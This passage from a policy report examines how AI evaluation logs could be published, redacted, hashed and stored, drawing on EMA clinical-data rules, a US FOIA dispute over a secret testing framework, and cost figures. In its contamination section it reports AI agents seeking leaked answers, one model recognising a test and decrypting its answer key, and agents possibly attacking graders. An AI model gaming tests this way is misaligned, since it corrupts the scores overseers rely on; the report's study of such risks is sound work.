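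EMA rejected 216 of the other 345 claims because the justification was insufficient and 172 because the information was already public. Some claims failed for more than one reason. The accepted claims included 39 about the exact composition of a product, 24 about laboratory methods and 18 about future development plans.

These figures suggest that companies claim much more than they can justify. However, EMA counted a claim again each time it appeared in a different document, so a few repeated claims could greatly affect the rate. The figures also come from the first year, when companies were still learning what EMA would accept, and drug companies may behave differently from AI developers. Even so, the Californian and Illinois laws would not produce comparable figures, because they do not require anyone to accept or reject redactions.

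The amount of review work depends more on the number of confidentiality claims than on the number of pages. At 3,000 characters a page, the 3,000 transcripts in the example would fill about 2 million pages as plain text, more than EMA published that year. But if the only commercial secret were a passage of scaffold instructions repeated in every transcript, a reviewer could decide once whether to withhold it. EMA now offers companies advice on such repeated claims before they submit the full set of documents.

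Reviewing claims still takes staff. In the first year, EMA could not meet its target of publishing within 60 days of the final decision on a medicine, and 14 of the 54 applications failed its initial checks. The agency then had to leave London because of Brexit, and it cut back publication in 2018 and 2019 to protect its core work.

EMA's policy on publishing clinical data restarted with medicines whose committee opinions were due from September 2023, according to Mondaq's *Relaunch of the EMA's Policy on the Proactive Publication of Clinical Data*. The consultancy ProductLife Group, in *Getting Ready EMA Policy 0070 Clinical Data Publication Relaunch*, reported no plan to request data on medicines approved during the suspension, which would leave a permanent gap. It expected a second stage in 2024 that would include generic medicines, but that stage began with opinions in May 2025, and EMA's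 board had by then decided to leave generics out.

EMA also does not publish its conclusions on individual claims, so companies have to rely on general guidance and outside researchers can't tell whether EMA treats similar claims alike.

### Personal information in transcripts

Of the 54 applications, 38 contained case narratives, which describe what happened to individual patients. Companies blacked out the narratives entirely in 27 of those 38. The tiny share of pages with commercial redactions is therefore a poor guide to how much of the reports readers could use. EMA now says that companies should anonymise narratives and need a specific justification to remove them entirely.

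Evaluation transcripts raise similar problems because they are mostly free text. Some evaluators build tests from real conversations between users and a chatbot, in which people may mention their illnesses, employers or children. Removing names is often not enough, because details such as age, location and dates can identify someone in combination. EMA calls these quasi-identifiers, and distinguishes them from direct identifiers such as a name or an email address. A user who mentions a rare illness, a small town and an unusual job may be easy to find.

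An evaluator can replace such details with more general ones, for example by giving an age range instead of an exact age, as EMA suggests. But the published question then differs from the one the model answered, so an outsider can read the run, though not repeat it exactly.

Agents also collect information about people who have nothing to do with the test. An agent that searches the web may copy names and phone numbers from the pages it opens into its log, and a file path may contain an employee's username. Programs can find and remove many of these details, but they may also remove details about fictional people. The customers in the airline test are fictional, and a reader needs their names and booking numbers to check whether the agent changed the right reservation. Evaluators could avoid some of these mistakes by giving the program a list of the fictional people.

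Anonymisation can also fail for technical reasons. In 2017 a company sent EMA a document with an unlocked redaction, so readers could see the text underneath. A member of the public noticed the day after publication, and EMA removed the files within a few hours. It judged the risk to patients negligible. With 3,000 transcripts on the open web, someone might download a badly redacted file before anyone noticed the mistake.

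EMA also asks companies to watch for new methods of identifying people and to reassess the risk. This can help with future releases but cannot bring back copies already downloaded.

### The twelve testers

Only twelve people attempted the example's tasks, and they may be specialists who know one another. The university group would probably begin by replacing their names with codes, such as "Tester 7". EMA warns that this is not anonymisation, because the rest of the record may still identify the person. Anyone who identified Tester 7 would also learn how that person did on every task.

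Under one measure in EMA's guidance, the probability of identifying a person is 1 divided by the number of people in the data who share the same quasi-identifiers. For public release, EMA suggests that this probability should not exceed 0.09 for anyone in the data, though a company can justify another limit.

If nothing distinguishes the twelve testers from each other, the risk for each is 1/12, or 0.083, which is just below the limit. With eleven testers it would be 0.091, just above it. Publishing almost any detail about the testers would also break the limit. For example, if seven lived in the United States and five in Britain, giving their countries would raise the risk to 1/7, or 0.14, for the Americans and 1/5, or 0.20, for the British. Adding years of experience might leave one tester alone in a category, with a risk of 1.

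Even the figure of 0.083 assumes that the records look alike. A full recording of someone's work shows their wording, habits and mistakes, which a colleague might recognise. The times they worked could also identify them. EMA suggests moving all of a person's dates by the same random amount, or replacing them with the number of days since the study began. The group could similarly give times as minutes since the start of each task, which would hide the testers' working hours but not their style of working.

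The safest useful release is probably the total results for each task. The group could publish how many testers attempted the task, how many succeeded and roughly how long they took, along with the instructions and tools they received. Outsiders could then recalculate the average human score, but they could not see whether one very good tester had raised it, because that would require linking each person's results across tasks. EMA accepts the same trade-off in medicine, where following a patient through a study makes the data more useful but the patient easier to identify.

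The full recordings could go to approved researchers under contract. EMA accepts a higher risk when the recipients are bound by security and privacy controls. The group should tell the testers before they start who will see what. If the consent form promises that only the research team will see the recordings, the group may have to ask all twelve for consent again.

### Model providers' terms

Each vendor whose model the university group tested sets its own terms. Such terms commonly forbid customers from using a model's output to train competing models. If the group posts its transcripts on the open web, a rival company that never agreed to those terms could train on them. The group can attach a licence that forbids this, but has little chance of enforcing it.

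A vendor's terms could also bar customers from publishing test results without permission, as some database companies' licences have done. A funder that requires release should therefore expect grantees to check the terms before testing. Such terms have not always prevented release, since Kapoor and colleagues published all their logs.

The large frontier developer avoids this problem because it tests its own models. It may still have to consider an outside company's tools or data if its agents used them.

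### The fifteen licensed tasks

Suppose the licence for the 15 tasks allows the university group to use them for research but not to share their text. The 225 transcripts would contain much of that text, because the agents read the documents and quoted from them. The group could not publish the transcripts or the 15 GB of environment files as they are.

It could probably still publish whether each run passed, since copyright does not protect such facts, unless the licence restricts publishing results. Outsiders need these results to check the score. The 15 tasks account for 75 of each model's 1,000 runs. If outsiders could see only the other 925 runs, and 490 of those succeeded, the full score could be anywhere from 49.0%, if all 75 missing runs failed, to 56.5%, if they all succeeded. Adding the 75 results to a published table would let outsiders calculate the exact score.

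In the transcripts, the group could replace each licensed passage with a reference to the document and page, so that readers with their own licence could put the passages back. A program can easily find exact copies of the text, but someone would have to decide how to handle an agent's paraphrases. The group could also ask the owner for permission to share the full transcripts with approved researchers. The owner may be more willing to allow this than open publication, particularly if it sells the tasks as a test.

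If the large frontier developer had to publish transcripts under a law with SB 53's redaction clause, it could remove the licensed passages on the ground that publishing them would break federal copyright law. It would have to describe each redaction and keep the originals for five years. It would have much weaker grounds under the clause for withholding the 75 results for each model.

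## Withholding test questions and dangerous content, and giving limited access instead

Releasing trade secrets or personal information would harm the people or companies they belong to. Releasing evaluation files can also cause harms that open-data rules did not have to deal with. Air-pollution measurements are just as useful after publication, but a test question may stop measuring anything once a model has seen the answer. A record of a successful cyberattack could help someone repeat the attack, whoever owns the record.

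### How questions and answers reach a model

A model trained on a test question may answer it from memory. Developers try to filter out known tests by searching for matching passages, but the filter can miss paraphrases, translations, and transcripts in which an agent works through the task in its own words. If one model passed 530 of the university group's 1,000 runs, its transcripts contain 530 worked solutions, even if the group never publishes the answer key.

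An agent with a web browser can also find answers during the test, as some did on AssistantBench. Kirgis and colleagues cite a related case in which OpenAI's o3 looked for a solution that had leaked into a file's metadata but didn't find it. A failed search doesn't change the score, so evaluators can see it only in the log.

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found leaked answers or the answer key for 11 of the 1,266 difficult web research questions in BrowseComp. On nine of them, the model came across answers that had leaked onto the web, for example in academic papers. On the other two, it guessed that it was taking a test, worked out which one, then found and decrypted the answer key. The 11 questions are 0.9% of the test, so the effect on the score was small. The rate could be higher for tests whose answers are on the web in plain text.

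Evaluators who find a leak still have to work out how much it matters. Kirgis and colleagues advise them to compare how often a behaviour occurs in passed and failed runs. If 30 of a model's 1,000 runs opened a page containing the answer but 28 of those 30 failed anyway, the leak can have raised the score by at most 0.2 percentage points. Outsiders need the transcripts to make this calculation, but publishing them makes it more likely that later models will have seen the answers.

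### Remedies for contamination

An evaluator can keep the questions private, which protects them well as long as the vendors of the tested models don't keep and reuse what they receive. But this also stops outsiders from finding faulty questions. Two teams found some in the airline test, whose tasks are public.

A compromise is to publish a random sample of tasks and keep the rest private. If the university group published 40 of its 200 tasks, outsiders could judge the quality of the tasks, and the group could compare each new model's scores on the two sets. A model that scored 70% on the public tasks and 53% on the private ones might have trained on the public tasks. But with only 40 public tasks, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in twenty, so the group would need to see it in several models or publish more tasks.

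Canaries are long random codes that evaluators put in every file of a test so that developers can exclude any document containing the code from their training data. The code also helps detect contamination, because a model that can reproduce it has probably trained on something that contained it. Google and its collaborators put one in BIG-bench, a large collection of language model tests, and in 2024 outside users reported that a version of GPT-4 could reproduce it. That doesn't prove GPT-4 had seen the questions, since people also quote the code when discussing it. Canaries only work if developers choose to look for them, and they fail when someone copies a question without the code.

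Encryption does not depend on developers' goodwill. Kapoor and colleagues publish their leaderboard's logs in encrypted form, with a tool to decrypt them. A program that collects web pages for training data gets only scrambled text, while a researcher needs one extra step to read the logs. But an agent that can search the web and write code can also decrypt data when the information needed to do so is public, as it was for BrowseComp's encrypted answers. Giving out the password only on request would prevent this, but that is a form of gated access.

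Some evaluators replace their questions regularly, so that few are old enough to have reached a model's training data. This makes scores harder to compare over time. Suppose an evaluator replaces 50 of its 200 tasks every six months, and a new model scores 60% on the current set after an older model scored 53% on the previous one. The new model might have scored higher only because the new tasks are easier. The evaluator could compare the models on the 150 shared tasks, but these have been exposed for longest. It could also run the older model on the new tasks, as long as the vendor still offers that model.

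Replacing tasks works well with delayed release. When the group retires 50 tasks, it can publish them with all 750 of their transcripts, since the tasks no longer need to be secret. Until then, outsiders could use the item-level results, which give away no answers. This seems the best arrangement for tasks that raise no other problem. It needs a final publication date, because otherwise an evaluator could avoid publishing a task by never retiring it.

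### Dangerous content

Evaluators who test whether models could help someone build a weapon can write questions that are safer to publish. WMDP, a 2024 set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons, covers knowledge related to dangerous skills and leaves out questions considered too sensitive to publish. The Virology Capabilities Test of 2025 covers practical laboratory problems, and its makers share it selectively instead of posting it online. A test that is safe to publish is probably a weaker measure of the real danger, because a model could know the related facts and still be unable to help with the difficult steps.

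There is no common standard for deciding what to cut from a transcript. A sensible reviewer would ask whether a passage gives readers something they couldn't easily find elsewhere, and whether it explains how to get past a step where people usually get stuck. Reviewers also have to consider files together, because passages that are harmless alone may together form a set of instructions. The transcript of a failed run can be as dangerous as that of a successful one if the agent got everything right except the last step. Removing the agent's answer isn't enough if its reasoning or the grader's notes contain the same information.

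Cyber and biological material differ in how long they stay dangerous. A software flaw stops being useful to attackers once nearly everyone has installed the fix. Security researchers already plan around this. Google's Project Zero team, for example, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A dangerous laboratory method has no equivalent fix, so waiting two years makes it no safer to publish.

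Language models can help screen transcripts, but their mistakes matter more here than in ordinary log analysis. Kirgis and colleagues similarly argue that when events are rare and serious, evaluators should mainly avoid missing cases, because people can easily check false alarms. Suppose 90 of the 300 transcripts from the attack tasks contain a usable attack, and a screening model catches 95% of them. Publishing everything it did not flag would release four or five transcripts with usable attacks. It is safer to withhold all the transcripts from a dangerous task until a person has reviewed them.

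The same model would be more useful for checking the 2,475 transcripts that raise no obvious problem, because an agent might write attack code in those too, for example to break into the grader. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of them, a person would have about 25 extra files to read.

### The US government's undisclosed testing framework

National security can justify withholding more than dangerous passages. In 2026 the US government declined to publish even the rules under which it tests new models.

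President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

Officials also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it early to "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The order says that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing. It lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but doesn't require them to publish anything.

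Whitford's *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (2026) reported in July that technology companies and policy groups were already worried about a lack of openness before officials finished the AI framework. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only participating companies would see the details, and the White House met selected firms on 4 August.

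Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court brief from a US nonprofit, collects press reports on what the framework contains. The framework reportedly covers only closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but does not clearly define those terms. During the 30-day review, the developer would reportedly keep the model in a high-security environment, restrict its own employees' access and log every use.

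### The request for the records

On 7 August, Protect Democracy filed FOIA requests with the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office, the Treasury and an office of the Commerce Department. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority behind it, and for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software flaws that companies find with AI. ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. By 1 September no agency had produced a record, and Protect Democracy sued.

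The White House science office then released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), posted on 15 September, includes images of them. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, found nearly everything of interest blacked out. The pages showed almost nothing except that the office's director and the US chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions.

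The parties reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The most detailed account of the refusal is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from a small news site. In a letter of 30 October, ONCD said that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Its index, which describes each record without revealing it, lists:

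- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which the government cites as the record on legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, naming trusted partners whom officials had cleared for early access.

Bot Mutiny found no index entry described as the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. It had also found no court ruling on the refusal when it published its account on 6 November.

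### Reasons for and against the secrecy

The government withheld the framework on national security grounds, under a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and under the exemption that protects presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice. It withheld the draft order under that same exemption. It withheld the partner lists on grounds of national security, the 2015 law and commercial confidentiality, because it had derived them from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence.

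Before the lawsuit, an unnamed White House official told Axios that although things were unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The White House also argued that parts of the process must stay secret because national security tests may contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

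That argument is strong for the test questions and the threshold, since an adversary could use them to learn what the government can detect. It is weaker for the rules of the process. Protect Democracy notes that the executive order calls for classifying only the benchmarking process. The order doesn't stop officials from classifying more, but the August remark suggests they considered at least some of this material unclassified. The claim of internal deliberation also looks doubtful, because the document was finished and officials had discussed its contents with companies.

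Whether to withhold the partner lists is harder to decide. A company has an ordinary commercial interest in keeping its customers' names private. But early access to a powerful model is valuable, and without the lists the public can't tell whether officials chose the partners fairly. Writing for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before and shouldn't expect blind trust.

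In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute agrees with the government that officials should withhold information that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. He wants them to use specific restrictions, and to publish the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging one. He argues that outside evaluation exists to give the public a second opinion on a company's safety claims. If nobody knows who the evaluators are or what they look for, the public has to take the government's word as well as the company's.

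Protect Democracy did not request evaluation logs, so its lawsuit does not settle whether a court would protect them. But the case shows how a national security exception could weaken a disclosure rule. FOIA requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from exempt material, and ONCD concluded that it could separate nothing in 60 pages. A rule could require more, for example that the evaluator always publish the name of the test, the number of runs and the date.

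The government has also become less open about its own tests. CAISI, which published the cheating analysis mentioned earlier, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It has stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026), and Congress began asking why in August. Staff now report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more influence and more money than the $10 million a year it gets now. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice says that treating model safety as a national security matter pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

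Six companies signed a separate voluntary accord with the White House in September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and aim to have board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027. None of the milestones announced on 3 December involves publishing test results.

### Contracts, reading rooms and delays

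Evaluators have several options between publishing a file and withholding it. Kirgis and colleagues want protocols that combine redaction with gated access for independent evaluators. They think such protocols can address concerns about contamination, trade secrets and privacy.

A data-use agreement is a contract between whoever holds the files and the person who receives them. It typically names the people who may read the files, limits what they may do with them, and requires them to store the files securely and delete them afterwards. For evaluation logs, it should also forbid training models on them. The holder can sue someone who breaks the contract, but can't recover a file that has spread. The agreement should give the holder a short time to check draft articles for dangerous details, but no power to block criticism.

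Alternatively, the reviewer can read the files on the holder's own computers, in person or through a secure remote connection. Illinois lets developers protect secrets from auditors this way. This arrangement reduces the risk of leaks, but the reviewer depends on the holder for tools and time. A reviewer who can scroll through transcripts but can't run a search or rerun the grader will check far fewer of them. The holder also needs to let the reviewer report some findings, such as the number of grading errors and a general description of each.

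A fixed delay suits material that becomes less sensitive with time. The rule can tie release to a date, to an event such as a software fix, or to whichever comes first. An independent party should hold the files during the delay, because the evaluator may close or lose interest before the files are due for release.

Delay can also make a release useless. Protect Democracy argues that each new model approval under the framework applies hidden rules that nobody can examine in time to matter. It cites cases in which US courts ordered agencies to act faster because the records would soon lose their value, including one over documents sought during an impeachment trial. It had asked for the framework records by 30 September, ahead of decisions in Congress and in California's legislature. The refusal came 12 weeks after the original request.

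### Committing to a log with a hash

An evaluator who delays releasing files could alter them in the meantime. If the evaluator publishes a cryptographic hash of the files at the start of the delay, others can detect any change when the files are released. A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short code. The widely used SHA-256 function always produces a 64-character code. The word "hello" gives a code beginning 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code, or to work out a long, unpredictable file from its code.

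For the 300 transcripts from the attack tasks, the procedure would be:

1. When the runs finish, the evaluator saves each transcript in its final form and adds a random string to it.
2. The evaluator calculates the hash of each file, which gives 300 codes.
3. It publishes the codes, labelled by task, model and run, in an archive that records the date and doesn't allow changes. The codes take up about 19 KB.
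4. Later, it gives a reviewer or the public one of the transcripts, including its random string.
5. The recipient calculates the hash and compares it with the published code. If they match, the file has not changed since the evaluator published the code.

The random string prevents guessing. Five pass-or-fail results have only 32 possible combinations, so without the string anyone could hash all 32 and see which one matched.

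A matching code doesn't prove that a transcript is genuine or that every run was disclosed. An evaluator can invent a transcript and hash it, and the code will still match. It can also run the test three times and publish codes only for the best attempt. Publishing the planned number of runs before testing starts would make missing runs easier to notice. In the earlier example of a group that repeated 60 crashed runs, a complete list would have 1,060 codes instead of 1,000. Records from someone else, such as the vendor's usage figures, could confirm the total.

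The hash also can't restore a lost file, so the evaluator still has to keep the original. Any change to the file, even saving it in another format, produces a different hash, so a reader can't check a redacted transcript against the hash of the full one. To allow redaction, the evaluator can hash every message separately, each with its own random string. Readers can then check the messages they receive and see how many are missing. At 100 messages per transcript, the 300 transcripts would need 30,000 hashes, or about 2 MB.

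### Clinical trial data platforms

Medical researchers have more than a decade of experience with controlled access. EMA publishes clinical reports, but researchers who want individual patients' records usually request them through a platform. GSK started one, ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, in 2013, and other drug companies joined it. Yale University runs another, the YODA Project, and a nonprofit opened Vivli in 2018.

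The procedures are broadly similar. A researcher picks a trial from a catalogue and submits a proposal that states the research question, the analysis plan and any conflicts of interest. The company or platform checks whether it can supply the data. Independent reviewers then judge the scientific merit, and the researcher's institution signs a data-use agreement. Researchers often have to work in a secure online environment, from which they can take results but not patient records. Project Data Sphere, a cancer research platform, lets registered users access much of its data without reviewing a proposal.

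Reviewers appear to reject few of the proposals they receive for using clinical trial data. Others fail because the data aren't available, the lawyers can't agree on a contract or the researcher gives up. Demand was low at first. According to a 2016 count in the medical journal JAMA, researchers had requested data from only about 15% of the more than 3,000 trials on three platforms. Most wanted to study new questions, and few wanted to check a trial's original result.

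Checks made through limited access can still matter. A 2001 article on Study 329, a GSK trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in teenagers, described the drug as effective and generally well tolerated. Independent researchers reanalysed the trial and reported in the BMJ in 2015 that paroxetine worked no better than a placebo and caused more harm. They had to read the patients' records through GSK's remote-access system, which was so slow to use that they examined the detailed forms of only about a third of the 275 patients.

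The low demand suggests that gated access to evaluation logs wouldn't attract many requests, though AI researchers might make more use of it. The medical platforms review requests for scientific merit. Reviewers applying that test to AI evaluations may turn down someone who only wants to recheck a score, so a rule should accept verification as a sufficient reason. The platforms also require months of paperwork, which is tolerable for a drug that doctors will prescribe for years but could take longer than a commercial AI model stays on the market. A deadline of about 30 days for a decision would help. Someone other than the developer whose result is in question should make that decision, just as Yale, not the drug company, decides on requests to YODA.

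### The twenty attack tasks

The 20 tasks with attack details needn't all have the same restrictions. Suppose a security specialist reviews them and sorts them as follows.

| Type of task | Tasks | Transcripts | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old software flaws that nearly everyone has fixed | 12 | 180 | Same as ordinary tasks, with release when the evaluator retires them |
| Flaws that the software's makers have not yet fixed | 5 | 75 | Secure access now, and public release 90 days after a fix |
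| General attack methods that no single fix would stop | 3 | 45 | Secure access, with a new review every two years |

Only 120 of the 3,000 transcripts (4%) would then need special protection because of dangerous content. The evaluator should also tell the software's makers about the five unfixed flaws as soon as it finds them, because otherwise the 90-day period might never start.

The evaluator could immediately publish the pass or fail result of each of the 300 runs, along with the hashes and a one-line description of each task. Criminals could to some extent use the results to learn which model is best at attacks, but large frontier developers already have to publish summaries of such results.

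The published results would also make a secure review more reliable. In the Illinois example, the grader failed 60 of a model's 100 attack runs, 12 of them wrongly. A reviewer could use the public table to choose 15 of the 60 failed runs at random and ask to read them, with a 98% chance of including at least one of the 12 errors. Because the hashes were published beforehand, the developer couldn't correct or replace those transcripts without detection after learning which ones the reviewer wanted.

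## What it costs to prepare and keep evaluation logs

Before the university group can publish anything, someone has to sort the attack tasks, replace the licensed passages and remove details that could identify the testers. The group's costs up to release are:

- review and redaction of the material that should stay private
- curation, which means checking, documenting and formatting the files so that others can use them
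- deposit, which is the fee a repository charges to accept them.

After release, the costs are:

- storage, including backup copies
- moving files to new formats as old ones fall out of use
- answering requests for the restricted files
- keeping the old test environments runnable.

For a set of logs this size, storage costs very little, and nearly everything else is staff time.

### What cost studies have found

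The National Academies' *Life-Cycle Decisions for Biomedical Data* (2020), a report by a committee advising the US National Library of Medicine, similarly concludes that staff are likely to account for most of the total cost of keeping biomedical data, whichever institution holds them. Because the committee thought circumstances varied too much for a formula or an average figure, it listed questions for forecasters about matters such as the size and complexity of the data, confidentiality and technical standards.

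The National Academies also warn that early decisions can make later work much cheaper or prohibitively expensive. Strict documentation rules shift work from archivists to the people who collect the data. An evaluator can take minutes to set its software to record the version of every tool on the day of the test, whereas working out the versions three years later could take days or be impossible.

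*Making Research Data Publicly Accessible* (Hofelich Mohr, Carlson and colleagues, 2024) has the most detailed measured figures on the cost of managing and sharing research data. It reports a survey of researchers at six large US research universities who had completed federal grants between 2013 and 2022. The 91 who gave figures had spent an average of $29,800 per project, or 5.83% of the award. The percentage was much higher for small grants.

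| Size of award | Average award | Average spending on data | Share of award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest quarter | $149,000 | $17,600 | 15.27% |
| Middle half | $639,000 | $29,200 | 4.25% |
| Largest quarter | $6,560,000 | $41,000 | 1.05% |

In every group, staff cost about twice as much as equipment, software and storage. The universities' libraries, computing departments and research offices also spent an average of about $750,000 a year of their own money on these services, and libraries spent the most.

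These figures are rough. Only 8.4% of the researchers contacted responded to the survey, and many respondents gave no figures. Respondents had to remember spending from years earlier, and some left out their own time. The survey also counted only one year's pay for staff who may have worked on the data for several years. Hofelich Mohr and colleagues therefore think the true costs were higher. But the survey covered all data management during a grant, which respondents found hard to separate from ordinary good practice, so a group that already keeps its files in order would spend less than $29,800 to comply with a new release rule.

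Researchers who shared data through their university's own repository reported spending $7,200 on average, compared with $35,000 for those who used other methods. Only 16 people had used a university repository, and their universities probably absorbed some of the cost. Each additional data task that researchers did without institutional or outside help was associated with about $2,700 more in spending, but the number of such tasks explained only 8% of the variation in spending between projects.

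Better figures may take years to collect. The Association of Research Libraries, which took part in the survey, asked for $742,957 in its proposal *Institutional Functional and Economic Models for Public Access to Research Data* to fund a three-year follow-up on universities' costs.

### What repositories charge

Repository fees are easier to estimate. Dryad, a nonprofit repository, charges once per dataset. It said it changed its fees in 2025 because larger datasets cost more to curate and preserve (Dryad, 2025). An author without a sponsoring institution or journal pays $180 for up to 10 GB and $1,750 for up to 250 GB (Dryad, *Submission costs*). The university group could deposit its 6 GB of transcripts for $180, or the transcripts and the 200 GB of environment files together for $1,750.

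Authors who can't afford the fee can ask for a waiver, but Dryad does not grant waivers above 10 GB. A group with no money left could therefore publish its transcripts there for free but not the environment. Universities that join as partners pay by the number of datasets. Dryad's *Institutional partner fees* lists a yearly publishing charge of $1,650 for 6 to 15 standard-sized datasets, or $110 to $275 each.

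Other repositories charge less for large files. In late 2024 Figshare charged $875 per 250 GB for its Figshare+ service, which included a review of the dataset's description and a spot check of the files.

None of these fees covers redaction. If Dryad's curators cannot publish a dataset because it contains information about human subjects or conflicts with a licence, the author gets a refund, possibly minus $25, but still has to do the redaction. The group would also have to store the 120 attack transcripts that need secure access somewhere other than an open repository.

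### Storage

The table shows what a year's storage would cost at published prices. The Google and Backblaze prices come from the companies themselves. The Amazon prices come from a guide by CloudZero, which sells tools for tracking cloud spending.

| Service | Price per GB per month | 6 GB of transcripts | All 206 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3 Standard | $0.023 | $1.66 | $56.86 |
| Google standard | $0.02 | $1.44 | $49.44 |
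| Backblaze | $0.00695 | $0.50 | $17.18 |
| Google archive | $0.0012 | $0.09 | $2.97 |
| Amazon Deep Archive | $0.00099 | $0.07 | $2.45 |

Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists hourly rates, which the table converts at 730 hours a month. Archive services are cheap because they are meant for files that people rarely open, and providers may charge extra for reading them.

A careful group would keep copies with two companies, in case one loses the files or closes the account. A main copy at Amazon's standard rate and a second in Google's archive service would cost about $60 a year. The group would also occasionally recalculate the files' hashes and compare them with the published ones to check for corruption. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, charges $0.004 per GB for this, or about $1 for everything, according to its price list, *Amazon S3*.

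Downloads can cost more than storage if the files are popular. AWS gives an example price of $0.09 per GB, with the first 100 GB each month free. If 100 people downloaded all 206 GB in the same month, the group would owe about $1,850, roughly the cost of 30 years of storage. If they downloaded only the transcripts, the group would owe about $45. Some services include downloads in the storage price, up to a limit.

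The example's transcripts may be larger than real ones. Kapoor and colleagues collected more than 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, an average of about 115,000 per run. At roughly four characters per token, an average run takes up about half a megabyte, so 3,000 such runs would take up about 1.4 GB.

### Review and redaction

If a person spends five minutes on each of the 3,000 transcripts, the review takes 250 hours. At an assumed $60 an hour, including overheads, it costs $15,000, which would pay for 250 years of storage at $60 a year.

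Five minutes isn't long enough to read a transcript. A 2 MB plain-text file contains about 330,000 words, which would take 22 hours to read at normal speed. In five minutes, a reviewer could check passages flagged by a search and perhaps skim the agent's final answer.

Review can also cost more than the test did. Kapoor and colleagues spent $40,000, or $1.84 per run, while five minutes of review costs $5. At those rates, the university group would pay about $5,500 to run its test and $15,000 to review the results. Kapoor and colleagues' collection has since grown, and *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the total at about $46,000 for 242 agent runs, each of which is one agent's attempt at a whole benchmark. Running one agent on its full selection of the leaderboard's benchmarks costs a median of roughly $800.

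The group could save money by reviewing only a sample of the transcripts, or by having a program flag suspicious ones for people to check. In the table, people spend five minutes on each transcript unless otherwise noted.

| Method | Transcripts people check | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts, 2 minutes each | 3,000 | 100 | $6,000 |
| All transcripts, 5 minutes each | 3,000 | 250 | $15,000 |
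| All transcripts, 15 minutes each | 3,000 | 750 | $45,000 |
| Random tenth | 300 | 25 | $1,500 |
| Those a program flags | 420 | 35 | $2,100 |
| Those a program flags, plus 200 others | 620 | 52 | $3,100 |

A random sample shows how common a problem is but doesn't remove it from the transcripts nobody checked. If 28 of the 3,000 transcripts contained someone's personal details, a sample of 300 would have about a 5% chance of including none of them, so a clean sample can't rule out a few dozen such transcripts. Sampling works better for problems that come from the task itself. The group ran each task 15 times across the three models, so checking one transcript from each of the 200 tasks should reveal most tasks built on licensed or dangerous material. This would take 17 hours.

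The program flags 420 transcripts if 150 of the 3,000 contain something the group should remove. It catches 90% of those, or 135, and wrongly flags 10% of the other 2,850, or 285. People then check all 420. The program misses 15 transcripts, which the group would publish. If people also checked 200 of the transcripts that the program had passed, they would have about a 70% chance of finding at least one of the 15, which would show that the program needed work.

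Simple programs cost almost nothing to run. In an AWS example, a company pays $11.45 to filter confidential entries out of a million log files. That assumes someone has already written a filter that recognises confidential entries. A language model can make subtler judgements but costs more. The 6 GB of transcripts amount to about 1.5 billion tokens, so processing them once would cost $1,500 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens.

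Programs that look for patterns are good at finding email addresses, phone numbers and passwords. They tend to miss:

- details that identify someone only in combination
- an agent's paraphrase of a licensed document
- information in screenshots, or in text that the agent has encoded or split between several files
- trade secrets, which look like any other code or instructions to a program that doesn't know what the company keeps secret.

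Language models can catch some of these, but their mistakes are hard to predict, so people still have to review the dangerous tasks in full.

### Formats, access requests and old environments

There are no published figures for these costs in AI evaluation, so the estimates here are assumptions about how long the work takes.

Log formats change as testing software develops. A program can convert 3,000 files in a few minutes, but someone has to write or find the converter and check that no data was lost. If that took 20 hours every five years, the work would cost an average of $240 a year. The group should also keep the original files, because the converted files won't match the published hashes. A second set of transcripts would add less than $2 a year to the storage bill.

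Each request for restricted files involves checking the applicant, agreeing a contract and setting up access. At ten hours per request and five requests a year, the group would spend $3,000 a year. If demand is as low as it has been for clinical trial data, there might be many years with no requests, though someone would still have to be available to answer one.

Old environments are the hardest part to maintain. An environment depends on an operating system, software packages and sometimes outside services, any of which may change or disappear. Saving a complete system image, with every package at a fixed version, avoids many of these problems until the software that opens the image changes. If keeping the environment working took four days a year, it would cost $1,920 a year.

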